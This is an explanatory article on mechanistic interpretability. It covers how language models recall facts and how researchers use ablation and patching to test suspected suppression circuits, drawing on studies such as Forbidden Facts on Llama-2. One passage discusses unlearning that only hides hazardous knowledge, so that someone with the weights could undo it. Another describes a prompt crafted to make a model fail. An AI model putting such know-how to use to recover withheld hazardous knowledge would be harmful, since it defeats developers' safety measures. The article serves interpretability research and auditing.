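# Ablating suppression circuits in language models: what removing a learned suppressor does and does not show

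## How language models recall facts, and what it means to suppress one

A suppression circuit is a set of parts inside a language model that together lower the chance of an answer the model could otherwise give. Researchers test for one by ablation, which means replacing the activity of the suspected parts with something uninformative and checking whether the missing answer returns. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a neural network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms people can understand. The answers are mostly simple facts, such as the state a bridge stands in or the sport an athlete plays. A referent is the person, place, thing or fact that a name or description picks out. Recall means producing a correct fact about a referent from what the model learned in training.

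### From a prompt to the next word

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" to study Llama-2, a family of chat models from Meta. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At the last token, "of", the final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. When the prompt included an added instruction that forbade only the irrelevant word "floor", the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 answered "California" 96.3% of the time.

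Between input and output, each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

Several attention heads, working in parallel, produce the attention update. A head at "of" assigns a weight to each token up to and including that one, and brings in a weighted mix of information from those positions. Only heads move information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It maps the vector to a large number of simple units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the size of the residual stream.

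Since every update is an addition, the final vector at "of" is a sum of separate terms. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Wang and colleagues count 1,057 terms: the starting vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. The step from this sum to the logits is linear apart from a normalisation, so researchers can calculate how much a single head's term raises or lowers the logit for "California". *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses this technique, called direct logit attribution, and extends it to show which earlier tokens a head's contribution came from. The technique captures only a head's direct effect on the logits and misses any effect the head has by changing the inputs to later heads and MLP blocks.

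### The usual account of factual recall

The standard description of recall comes largely from experiments in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). According to this description, MLP blocks in the early layers build up information about the bridge at the subject's last token, "Bridge", such as that it is in San Francisco and that it is a landmark. Information about the relation ("is in the state of") moves to the final token, "of". Attention heads in later layers then use the relation to select the matching attribute from the vector at "Bridge" and carry it to "of", where it raises the logit for "California".

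Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 queries per model that the model already answered correctly. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect occurred at earlier layers, which is why the account says the relation arrives before the extraction. The researchers also converted the vector at the subject's last token into its 50 best-matching vocabulary entries and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, the share was close to half. Zeroing a run of early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention blocks cut it by less than 30%. The evidence for the extraction step is weaker. In 68.2% of GPT-2's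 queries, at least one layer's attention update at the final position had the eventual answer as its top token, but in the remaining queries, nearly a third, this measure found no extraction by attention.

A team at Google DeepMind studied a narrower case in more detail. They took 1,500 athletes for whom the open model Pythia 2.8B put more than half its probability on the right sport, and traced how it got from each name to "baseball", "basketball" or "football". The first two layers combine the pieces of the name at its final token. The next five MLP blocks turn the combined name into a representation from which a linear readout can identify the sport, and a few attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, pass the result on. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a three-way readout built from that one head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The selection of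 athletes matters because the model may recall facts in a less orderly way when it gives them a lower probability.

Language models usually recall a fact through several mechanisms, even when the fact is well known. On prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", Chughtai and colleagues found some heads that read the subject and raise "Italy" and other things connected with the Colosseum, and others that read the relation and raise many countries. Either contribution may be too weak alone, but the model gives the correct answer because both add to it. Some subject-reading heads act regardless of the question. For example, one still raises "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan comes from. A head's positive contribution to an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model was about to give that answer.

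Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still treat the three-step account as standard, but note that later work has found retrieval spread over more mechanisms and positions. Two studies show the account's limits. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They found that early MLP blocks matter most in the GPT and Llama models, as expected, but that early attention layers contribute more in Qwen and in a DeepSeek model built on it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. This processing was complete by layer 4.6 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and by layer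 8 in Qwen3 8B, which fits the usual account. But no single layer sufficed for most facts, and for about four facts in five the search found another set of layers, deeper and longer, that also sufficed. It is unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives in normal operation, since the experiment forced them to. The three-step account holds up as a rough order of events, but it does not identify where in the model a particular fact is located.

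### Features, circuits and ways to intervene

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find out what a model represents by studying neurons one at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model spreads each concept across many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for feature directions, which are directions in the model's activity that each seem to represent one property. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each direction to a slider that attention heads and MLP blocks move as they write into the residual stream.

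A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding such directions. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activity vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock:

activity ≈ constant + (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

Training a sparse autoencoder penalises both its reconstruction error and the total strength of its features, so most strengths end up at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. That is good evidence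 that the feature does something related to its label. The set of features as a whole is less secure, because the researchers call it incomplete and report only that the reconstruction explains at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity.

A circuit is a connected set of components that together carry out a task. A component can be an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or a feature direction. Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by intervening on it. In patching, they run the model on two prompts, insert a component's activity from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. In ablation, they replace the activity with a value that should carry no information about the task, often zero or an average over many prompts. Patching can show which of two answers a component promotes, while ablation tests how the model behaves without the component's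 contribution.

### Suppressors

A suppressor is a component whose normal activity lowers the chance of an answer that other parts of the model support. Because the definition concerns a component's effect, identifying a suppressor requires removing the component, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and checking whether the answer becomes more likely. If no other part of the model supports "California", removing the component cannot reveal support for that answer, however negative the component's contribution looked.

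An attention head can suppress an answer such as "California" in several ways. It can lower the answer's logit directly. It can raise the logits of rival answers, which also lowers the answer's probability because softmax makes all the probabilities add up to one. Or it can act earlier, by changing what later heads pick up from the subject. A component's attention and weights don't reliably show whether it does any of this. In Llama-2, Wang and colleagues found a head that was not in the suppressing set, even though it attended more to a forbidden word and had more suppressive weights than one of the heads in the set.

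Some suppression comes from the prompt. In the experiment with the bridge, an instruction tells the model to answer truthfully but never to use a particular word. Forbidding "Florida" leaves the model free to answer correctly, while forbidding "California" rules out the correct answer. Across many facts, forbidding the correct answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one. Wang and colleagues patched components from runs with the correct answer forbidden into matching runs with a wrong one forbidden. Thirty-five of the 1,057 components (28 heads and 7 MLP blocks) were enough to reproduce the full suppression on average.

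A model can suppress an answer it has already given, just as it can suppress a forbidden word. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the MLP blocks promoted all three answers, including any already listed, and from about layer 28 both attention and MLP blocks suppressed the ones already listed. These prompt-driven cases are good tests of suppression because there is little doubt that the model knows the suppressed answer. Wang and colleagues kept only facts the model could state when allowed to, and Yan and Jia kept only lists that were entirely correct.

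A general tendency to decline is harder to interpret. Developers train chat models to decline to answer instead of inventing something, so a model asked about an unfamiliar name may reply that it has no information on that person. This is a knowledge refusal, which is different from refusing a harmful request. A suppressor behind it would lower the chance of any substantive answer when the name seems unfamiliar, rather than the chance of one word such as "California". Developers want this behaviour when the model never learned the name, but the same mechanism would block a real answer if the model had learned something about the person. The user would see the same reply in both cases.

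Suppression can also come from training a model to forget or withhold a subject, a practice called unlearning when the aim is to remove knowledge. Rewording the prompt harmlessly may not bring the answer back, because the training changes the model's weights, which apply to every prompt. The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters most in practice here. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget a hazardous subject, and an auditor asks about it and gets nothing useful. The training may have destroyed the knowledge, or it may have left the knowledge in place and stopped the model from expressing it, in which case someone with access to the weights might undo the block with little effort. The auditor's transcript would look the same in both cases, and also if the model had simply failed to retrieve the fact.

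Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, produced both outcomes in a network small enough to trace completely. The network, an autoencoder, compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, and measured how well its output for B still separated inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They first held the internal representation fixed in 30 networks, and suppression lowered the score to 0.504. Resetting a single number, the bias on B's output, to its old value raised the score to 0.820. When they let the representation change during suppression training, the same reset left the score at 0.501, and a simple classifier reading the network's internal state did barely better than chance, though more flexible classifiers still detected traces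 of B. The experiment shows that a network can stop reporting a feature in either way, but a 16-input autoencoder is very different from a language model, and the result gives no estimate of how often unlearning in large models hides a subject instead of erasing it.

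## Deciding in advance what result would count as evidence

When a chat model replies that it has no information about an athlete, it may never have learned the information, may fail to retrieve it, or may retrieve it but favour another response. A component may also be suppressing the answer. Ablation can help distinguish these explanations, but only if researchers decide beforehand what each one predicts. Otherwise they can interpret almost any change in the model's answers as a success.

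### Four explanations of a missing answer

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never learned from facts it fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied the answer in more than half of its graded responses, and as known only if it could also answer four separate questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without extended reasoning. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had failed to encode 85%. Missing knowledge is therefore a likely explanation when a small model fails to answer, and a less likely one when a large model fails on something in Wikipedia. These figures are weak evidence about people too obscure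 to appear there.

Recall can fail without any suppressor. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to name words from their definitions and kept the words that a model missed in all 21 attempts. Given the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time. When the prompt added that the word begins with "u", it gave the right word in all 20 samples. Across the English words, the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points over a plain retry, and a wrong letter lowered it. The experiment cannot fully distinguish whether the models retrieved the word or searched for one that fitted both the definition and the letter. The cue recovered only 2% of answers on 300 questions that were not about vocabulary, so researchers cannot simply reuse it to test recall of people and places.

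A model can also have the correct answer available and give a different one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability instruction-tuned models put on the correct answer as they began a wrong one. It was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model. This probably overstates how often the whole answer was available, because the measure looks only at the first token. A model on its way to "Adam Levine" gets credit for "Adam Smith", and about 80% of the cases were of this kind. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes such errors as a contest between two learned associations, or keys:

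odds of the right key = (prior of right key ÷ prior of wrong key) × (fit of question to right key ÷ fit of question to wrong key)

The wrong answer can win because training made its association stronger overall, or because the wording of the question fits it better.

When two answers compete, removing a component can raise the correct answer relative to the wrong one even if nothing was suppressing the correct answer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia models early in training on sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one name. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The correct continuation is "Mary", but at this stage the models preferred "John". The researchers replaced the output of heads that copy the repeated name with an average from other prompts, and "Mary"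 gained on "John" in all four models. They then used a stricter measure, the logit of "Mary" minus the higher of the logits for "John" and for a name absent from the prompt. On that measure, the gain was clear in only two of the four models.

A head that promotes a rival answer is a suppressor in the broad sense, but removing it should mainly lower the rival's logit. Removing a component that directly suppresses the correct answer should instead raise that answer's logit relative to all the alternatives.

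| Explanation | Correct answer's logit after removal | Answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | No gain on other plausible answers | Any new answers are right only as often as guesses |
| Learned but not retrieved | Little or no gain | Little change, though a cue or the original context may help |
| Outcompeted | Little change, while the rival's logit falls if the component promoted it | Correct answers appear where the correct answer was a close second |
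| Retrieved and suppressed | Gains on other plausible answers | Correct answers rise above guessing for withheld referents |

The explanations can overlap, since a component might hold back an answer by blocking its retrieval. The removed component might also control how readily the model answers questions, in which case removing it would make the model attempt more of them, whether or not it had learned the answers.

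### Three groups of referents

Researchers can detect this general tendency to answer only if they also ask about referents the model cannot have learned about. Samanta and colleagues had the same problem with their small autoencoder, where one attempted repair increased the output for the suppressed feature but produced even larger outputs for inputs that lacked it. A full test of a language model uses the same ablation with prompts about withheld, never-learned and ordinary known referents.

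Withheld referents are things the model seems to have learned about but does not name. The evidence that it learned about them has to come from outside the ablation, or the test cannot fail. If the prompt forbids a word, researchers can remove the ban and see whether the model gives the answer. If the model was trained to forget, they can question the version from before that training, although this shows only that the model once had the knowledge. If the model gives a knowledge refusal, they can use passage completion, as Calderon and colleagues did. Multiple choice gives weaker evidence. When Xia and colleagues removed the correct word from the four options, models still chose the wrong word that best fitted the definition in 28% to 41% of cases.

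Choosing referents because the model failed on them creates a further problem, since some failures happen by chance. Xia and colleagues sampled 20 more answers to their question without any cue, and the models produced 11% of the English words they had missed 21 times. Researchers should therefore measure the score before ablation in a fresh run, after choosing the referents.

Researchers usually invent the never-learned referents. Each one should match a withheld referent in type, length of name and familiarity of form. If the withheld referents are athletes and the invented ones are villages, a difference in attempts may come from the kind of question. Length matters because the early layers have to combine the tokens of a name before the model can use it. Familiarity matters because a model may decline a name just because it looks strange. The made-up words in the experiment by Xia and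 colleagues had this weakness. The models produced none of them in 1,600 English trials, but the researchers acknowledge that this result does not separate the effect of a word not being stored from the effect of a string not being a word. An ordinary first name and surname that together belong to no known athlete avoid most of this problem.

Ordinary known referents are ones the model already answers correctly, and they show whether the ablation leaves normal recall intact. Hardy and Padó (2026) used a similar comparison in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, which looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. Features counted as detectors only if removing them made ungrammatical sentences more likely, left grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affected the ungrammatical ones more. In each of six models, between 6 and 13 of the 13 grammatical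 phenomena significantly met the condition on ungrammatical sentences. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, significantly met all three conditions. If the researchers had measured only ungrammatical sentences, they would have seemed to find detectors in every model.

### What to score

The attempt rate, the number of correct answers and the correct answer's logit can change independently, so researchers need to score them separately. Calderon and colleagues scored each question by the share of answers that were correct, leaving out non-answers. That worked for their models, which rarely declined, but a model that attempted 10 questions out of 100 and got 9 right would also score 0.9. Counting every non-answer as an error would instead treat reluctance as ignorance. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma 2 9B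 and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

The logit can reveal a change too small to alter the answer. Researchers need to compare it with the logits of other answers of the same type, because an ablation can raise every logit equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. They also need to allow for different names and spellings of the same answer. In one question from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that begin its accepted names had a combined probability of about 0.50, but the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.31.

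A model can rank the right value above a few chosen alternatives without producing it as its answer. *ObserverBench* (2026) tested Qwen on a copying task, and 85% of prompts passed eligibility checks that included ranking the right value clearly above two alternatives. But Qwen produced that value as its next token on only 24% of the unfiltered prompts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), researchers often leave unstated their assumption that the chosen measure reflects the property they care about.

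Correct answers also need a guessing baseline. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) describes several ways a model can complete a fact correctly without having memorised it, such as relying on a person's name or the wording of the prompt. A model that knows nothing about an athlete called Giovanni may correctly guess that he is from Italy. To estimate how often this happens, researchers can pair each withheld referent with a matching invented one, instruct the model to guess, and check its answers about the invented one against the facts about the real one. If "Italy" comes up equally often for both, the name alone could account for the correct answers.

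### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher asks a model about 100 withheld and 100 never-learned referents. Before ablation, the model attempts 10 questions in each group. The researcher then removes a candidate suppressor, with one of two results:

| | Attempts, withheld | Attempts, never-learned | Correct, withheld | Difference in differences | d′ after ablation |
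|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 → 85 | 10 → 15 | 60 | 0.70 | 2.07 |
| Case B | 10 → 85 | 10 → 84 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Looking only at attempts on withheld referents, the researcher could not tell the cases apart. The difference in differences is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

Case A: (0.85 − 0.10) − (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.70

Case B: (0.85 − 0.10) − (0.84 − 0.10) = 0.01

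The never-learned group provides an estimate of how much the attempt rate would have risen anyway, but a poor match between the groups would make that estimate unreliable.

Signal-detection theory gives a second measure. It assumes that each question produces some amount of internal evidence that the model has something to say, and that the model answers when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. Here a hit is an attempt on a withheld referent, and a false alarm is an attempt on a never-learned one:

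d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.85) is about 1.04, z(0.84) about 0.99 and z(0.15) about −1.04. Before ablation, d′ is 0 and c is about 1.3. In case A, d′ rises to about 2.07 and c falls to 0. In case B, d′ is about 0.04 and c falls to about −1.0. The model answers more readily after ablation in both cases, but it treats withheld and never-learned referents differently only in case A. With 100 referents per group, the margin of error on each d′ is roughly 0.4, so the difference between the cases is far too large to be due to chance.

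These calculations count attempts, whether or not the answers are correct. A model could have a high d′ because it recognises familiar names, and still invent facts about them. Comparing the number of correct answers with what guessing would produce helps to check for this. If guesses were right 15% of the time, 85 guesses would produce about 13 correct answers, which is roughly what the model gets in case B. The 60 correct answers in case A are far more than guessing would explain. Case A therefore supports the claim that the ablation released knowledge the model already had. Case B supports the claim that the ablation lowered the threshold for answering, as real interventions have done when models invented facts about unfamiliar names. Case B does not show that the model never learned about the withheld referents, since it may have learned the facts and still be unable to retrieve them.

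In real models, the criterion can shift without much change in sensitivity. Dong and colleagues steered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model by adding a direction to its activations. The model's rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55%, its criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell slightly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compared successive models on tasks where they should sometimes decline to act. Between two DeepSeek models, sensitivity rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion shifted clearly towards acting. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion also shifted. Researchers should report both quantities because they can change together.

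### Necessary, sufficient, and neither

Even case A does not identify the mechanism. The result would look the same whether the removed component acted on the correct answer, on the words that open a refusal, or through another component. The ablation may also have activated a pathway the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work in which patching reproduced an output through disconnected and dormant components. Removing the same number of random components of the same kind would show whether the result depends on this particular component, but not how the component works.

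*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In a test of suppression, the behaviour is withholding the answer. Researchers test necessity by ablating the component and checking whether the answer returns. They test sufficiency by patching the component's activity into a run where the model would otherwise answer, and checking whether the answer disappears. Wang and colleagues reproduced the suppression of forbidden words by patching 35 components, which showed that those components were jointly sufficient but not that each one was necessary.

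A component can pass the insertion test and fail the ablation test, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this with logic gates, and the same reasoning applies to two suppressors, X and Y. If either can block the answer alone, inserting X is enough to block it, but removing X changes nothing because Y still works. If blocking the answer requires both, removing X releases the answer, but inserting X alone has no effect. A researcher who runs only the ablation would miss X in the first case and might mistake it for the whole mechanism in the second.

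In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tests whether a head that matters for a task also has the role it seems to have. Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B damaged its answers to clock-time problems about four times as much as its answers to any other kind, and restoring the leading head's activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. If that head carried the instruction to add, moving its activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should have favoured the addition answer. The move raised that answer's log-probability by 1.21, but activity from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34, so the experiment gave no evidence that the head carried the instruction.

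The evidence needed for a claim of necessity also depends on whether the claim concerns an average or a particular case. In case A, the ablation raises attempts on withheld referents from 10% to 85%, which establishes an average effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a claim about what would have happened on one prompt needs further assumptions about what stays fixed. They reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. In many of these, the ambiguity came from words such as "encodes" or "the circuit", so the problem may be more in the wording than in the experiments.

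### Fixing the predictions before the search

If a researcher searching for suppressors tested each of Llama-2's 1,057 components at the usual 5% significance level, about 53 would pass by chance even if none had an effect. The researcher can also choose among measures, prompts and ablation methods. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on one task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a claim about the circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Fixing the evaluation measure reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59%. The study covers one small model and one task, and the circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size. Still, a researcher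 who chose the settings after seeing the results could have supported either location.

Separate data guards against part of this problem. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) split 200 examples in half before calculating any head's effect, then used one half to choose five heads and the other to evaluate them. Dahiya and Blondin went further by using different names and sentence templates in the final evaluation prompts than in the prompts that supplied the replacement values. Researchers testing withheld referents should likewise split the data by referent, because the evaluation is not independent of the search if questions about the same athlete appear on both sides of the split.

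Before searching for components in the invented example, the researcher might require a difference in differences of at least 0.30, at least 30 correct answers on withheld referents, and a loss of no more than 5 percentage points on ordinary known referents. A large rise in attempts in both groups would count as evidence of a lowered threshold. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the researcher should not adjust them after seeing the results. *ObserverBench* required Qwen to choose correctly among three candidates 95% of the time before the search for heads could begin. Qwen reached 92.97%, and the run stopped before anyone saw any intervention results. The next version dropped this accuracy requirement and instead defined in advance which prompts were eligible. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) listed all its registered predictions and marked each as passed, failed or impossible to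 score.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration (recording hypotheses and analyses before an experiment) is more useful when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try many versions and report the one that worked. The paper is a reply to Horton and colleagues, who argued that preregistration has little use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. The paper's reasoning also applies to ablation, where another run may take only seconds. Preregistration still allows exploration, provided researchers label it as such and disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a hypothesis.

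## Finding the components that may be suppressing an answer

After fixing their predictions, researchers need to decide which components to ablate. They cannot test every combination, since the 1,057 components of the smallest Llama-2 model form more than 500,000 pairs alone, so they use measurements that take less compute to list candidate suppressors. They can calculate how much each component lowers the answer's logit, patch components between matched prompts, or work out from a component's weights which words it tends to lower. Each of these methods can miss real suppressors, and each can pick out components that have no special role in suppressing the answer.

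### Direct contributions to the answer's logit

Direct logit attribution measures what each component adds to a word's logit in the final sum:

contribution = (component's output × final scaling) · (output weights for the word)

The scaling comes from the normalisation before the output, and the output weights convert the final vector into the word's logit. A negative contribution means the component lowered the word's logit.

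*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) applied this to forbidden words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts asked for a one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to give the word without the ban, and in 44% when it was very likely to. In the second group, attention in the last layer lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.18 when the ban worked and by 0.78 when it failed. The MLP block raised the logit by 9.66 when the ban worked and by 12.43 when it failed. A search for negative contributions would find only the attention block, even though the MLP block accounts for about 2.8 of the 3.2 logits separating the two outcomes. Some difference was inevitable because Rana sorted the prompts by outcome, but the example shows that a component can help suppress a word by promoting it less.

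Researchers can look for such changes by comparing a component's contributions on two matched prompts. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) does this with negated and positive prompts. Attention in the middle layers promoted the negated concept but suppressed the positive answer only weakly. Researchers can compare the contributions of sparse autoencoder features in the same way, but the autoencoder's reconstruction error has sometimes received all of the attribution, leaving no feature to test.

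Direct attribution misses effects that pass through later components, so it favours components near the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this is why earlier studies of components that compensate for ablation found them only in late layers.

### Why a negative contribution is weak evidence

Even the answer a model actually gives faces a great deal of opposition. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, divided predictions in 18 models into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads (a channel is one of the numbers that make up a head's output). The contributions that lowered the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net push towards it. The comparison is with the net push, not with the total support:

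net push = total support − total opposition

If the opposition is seven times the net push, the support is eight times as large as that push, so the opposition to the model's preferred token was typically about seven-eighths as large as the support for it.

Oskin then checked whether this opposition targeted particular tokens, using pairs of passages that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. If one passage leads to "Paris" and the other to "London", a dedicated suppressor might push down "Paris", the losing token, in the second passage. In the six models tested, however, the losing token faced about as much opposition, relative to its support, as another plausible token did. In GPT-2, removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by 1.6, while the same operation raised the other plausible token's logit by 1.8. In at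 least 95% of pairs, the losing token still had a net positive push, and it lost because the winning token's push was stronger.

Some of the opposition hardly depends on the text. A component may add nearly the same vector at every position, and this constant part made up about half of the total in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen. Such a component could appear to suppress "California" even in a recipe. Researchers can subtract each component's average contribution before ranking the components, and check whether each one opposes the answer more than it opposes similar words. When Oskin removed the constant part, the comparison between losing tokens and other tokens gave the same result.

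These results do not rule out dedicated suppressors. Oskin used ordinary text rather than prompts that ban a word. Also, removing eight neurons or channels might barely affect a head that spreads its suppression over dozens of channels. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work on a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of whatever token the model is predicting. But components push strongly against nearly every token, so a large negative contribution is not enough to identify such a head.

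### Patching between matched prompts: the Forbidden Facts study

Matched prompts remove much of this background, because a constant push appears in both prompts and cancels out when the two are compared. Wang and colleagues based their 2023 study of Llama-2 on such pairs. They called a prompt competing if it forbade the correct answer, such as "California" for the location of the Golden Gate Bridge, and non-competing if it forbade a wrong one. Both prompts contained a ban, so the presence of a ban alone could not explain a difference between them.

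The thousandfold fall in the correct answer's odds is enough to take its probability from 96.3% to about 2.5%. The researchers kept only facts for which the odds fell at least a hundredfold. This gave them a strong effect to study, but it means the average does not show how well such bans usually work.

To find the components responsible, the researchers took the final sum of 1,057 terms from a non-competing prompt, replaced one term with its counterpart from the competing prompt, and recalculated the probability of the correct answer. Averaged over many facts, this gives each component a score:

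score of component i = log-odds(term i from the competing prompt, all other terms from the non-competing prompt) − log-odds(all terms from the non-competing prompt)

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). In base 10, a score of −0.3 means the component's term roughly halves the odds of the correct answer. Logarithms are convenient because the scores of components that act independently can be added.

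The researchers then ranked the components and replaced more and more terms at once, starting with the strongest suppressors. According to Wang and colleagues, about 15 components produced roughly 80% of the effect, and 35 produced all of it. On a log scale, 80% of a thousandfold fall is about 250-fold, so the remaining 20 or so components added only a factor of four. Replacing the other 1,022 terms made no difference on average. Some of those terms may still suppress the answer while others raise it, so the model may have more than 35 suppressors. An earlier count by the same method found 41 components in the 7-billion-parameter model, 37 in the 13-billion and 38 in the 70-billion, so the number barely changed with model size.

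The main experiment inserted suppressing activity from the 35 components into prompts that allowed the correct answer. It tested whether that activity was enough to suppress the answer, not whether removing the components would bring the answer back. The method is called first-order patching because it measures only a component's direct effect on the output. The replacement takes place in the final sum, after every component has run, so it cannot change what later components do. A head that marks the forbidden word for later heads might therefore score close to zero even if the suppression depends on it.

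Rana patched in the opposite direction, from runs without the ban into runs with it. Each patch replaced the residual stream at the final position after one layer, and the later layers then ran on the new value. Where the ban had worked, patching after any layer up to layer 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. The increase was 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. Because layer 27 is the last layer, 0.38 is the whole effect of the ban. The small increases at earlier layers suggest that the last two layers can apply the ban again by reading the instruction from other positions. Where the ban had failed, the same patches lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so on average the ban had made the word more likely. Replacing one layer's attention output changed the probability by no more than 0.10 in either group, so no single attention block at that position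 carried the whole effect.

### Reading a component's weights

Ranking the components does not explain how they work. For each of the 28 heads in their set, Wang and colleagues measured how much the head attended to the forbidden word and how strongly its weights suppressed a word it attended to. They estimated the second from the head's OV (output-value) matrix, which converts what the head reads into what it writes. A simple suppressor would score high on both. The most important heads did attend to the forbidden word, especially when it was the correct answer. But the heads varied widely on both measures.

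The researchers could not work out how the heads find the forbidden word. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions. Neither swapping the queries between competing and non-competing prompts nor changing the position information in the forbidden word's key changed the heads' attention to that word.

Some heads made almost any word they attended to less likely, and they attended to certain words even when the prompt had not forbidden those words. Wang and colleagues used this to deliberately make the 7-billion-parameter model fail. They took a prompt that forbade only "floor" and changed "an obedient assistant" to "an obedient assistant from California". The probability of "California" fell to 18%, and the model's top answer became "San Francisco". When they ablated only the strongest suppressing head, "California"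 became the top answer again.

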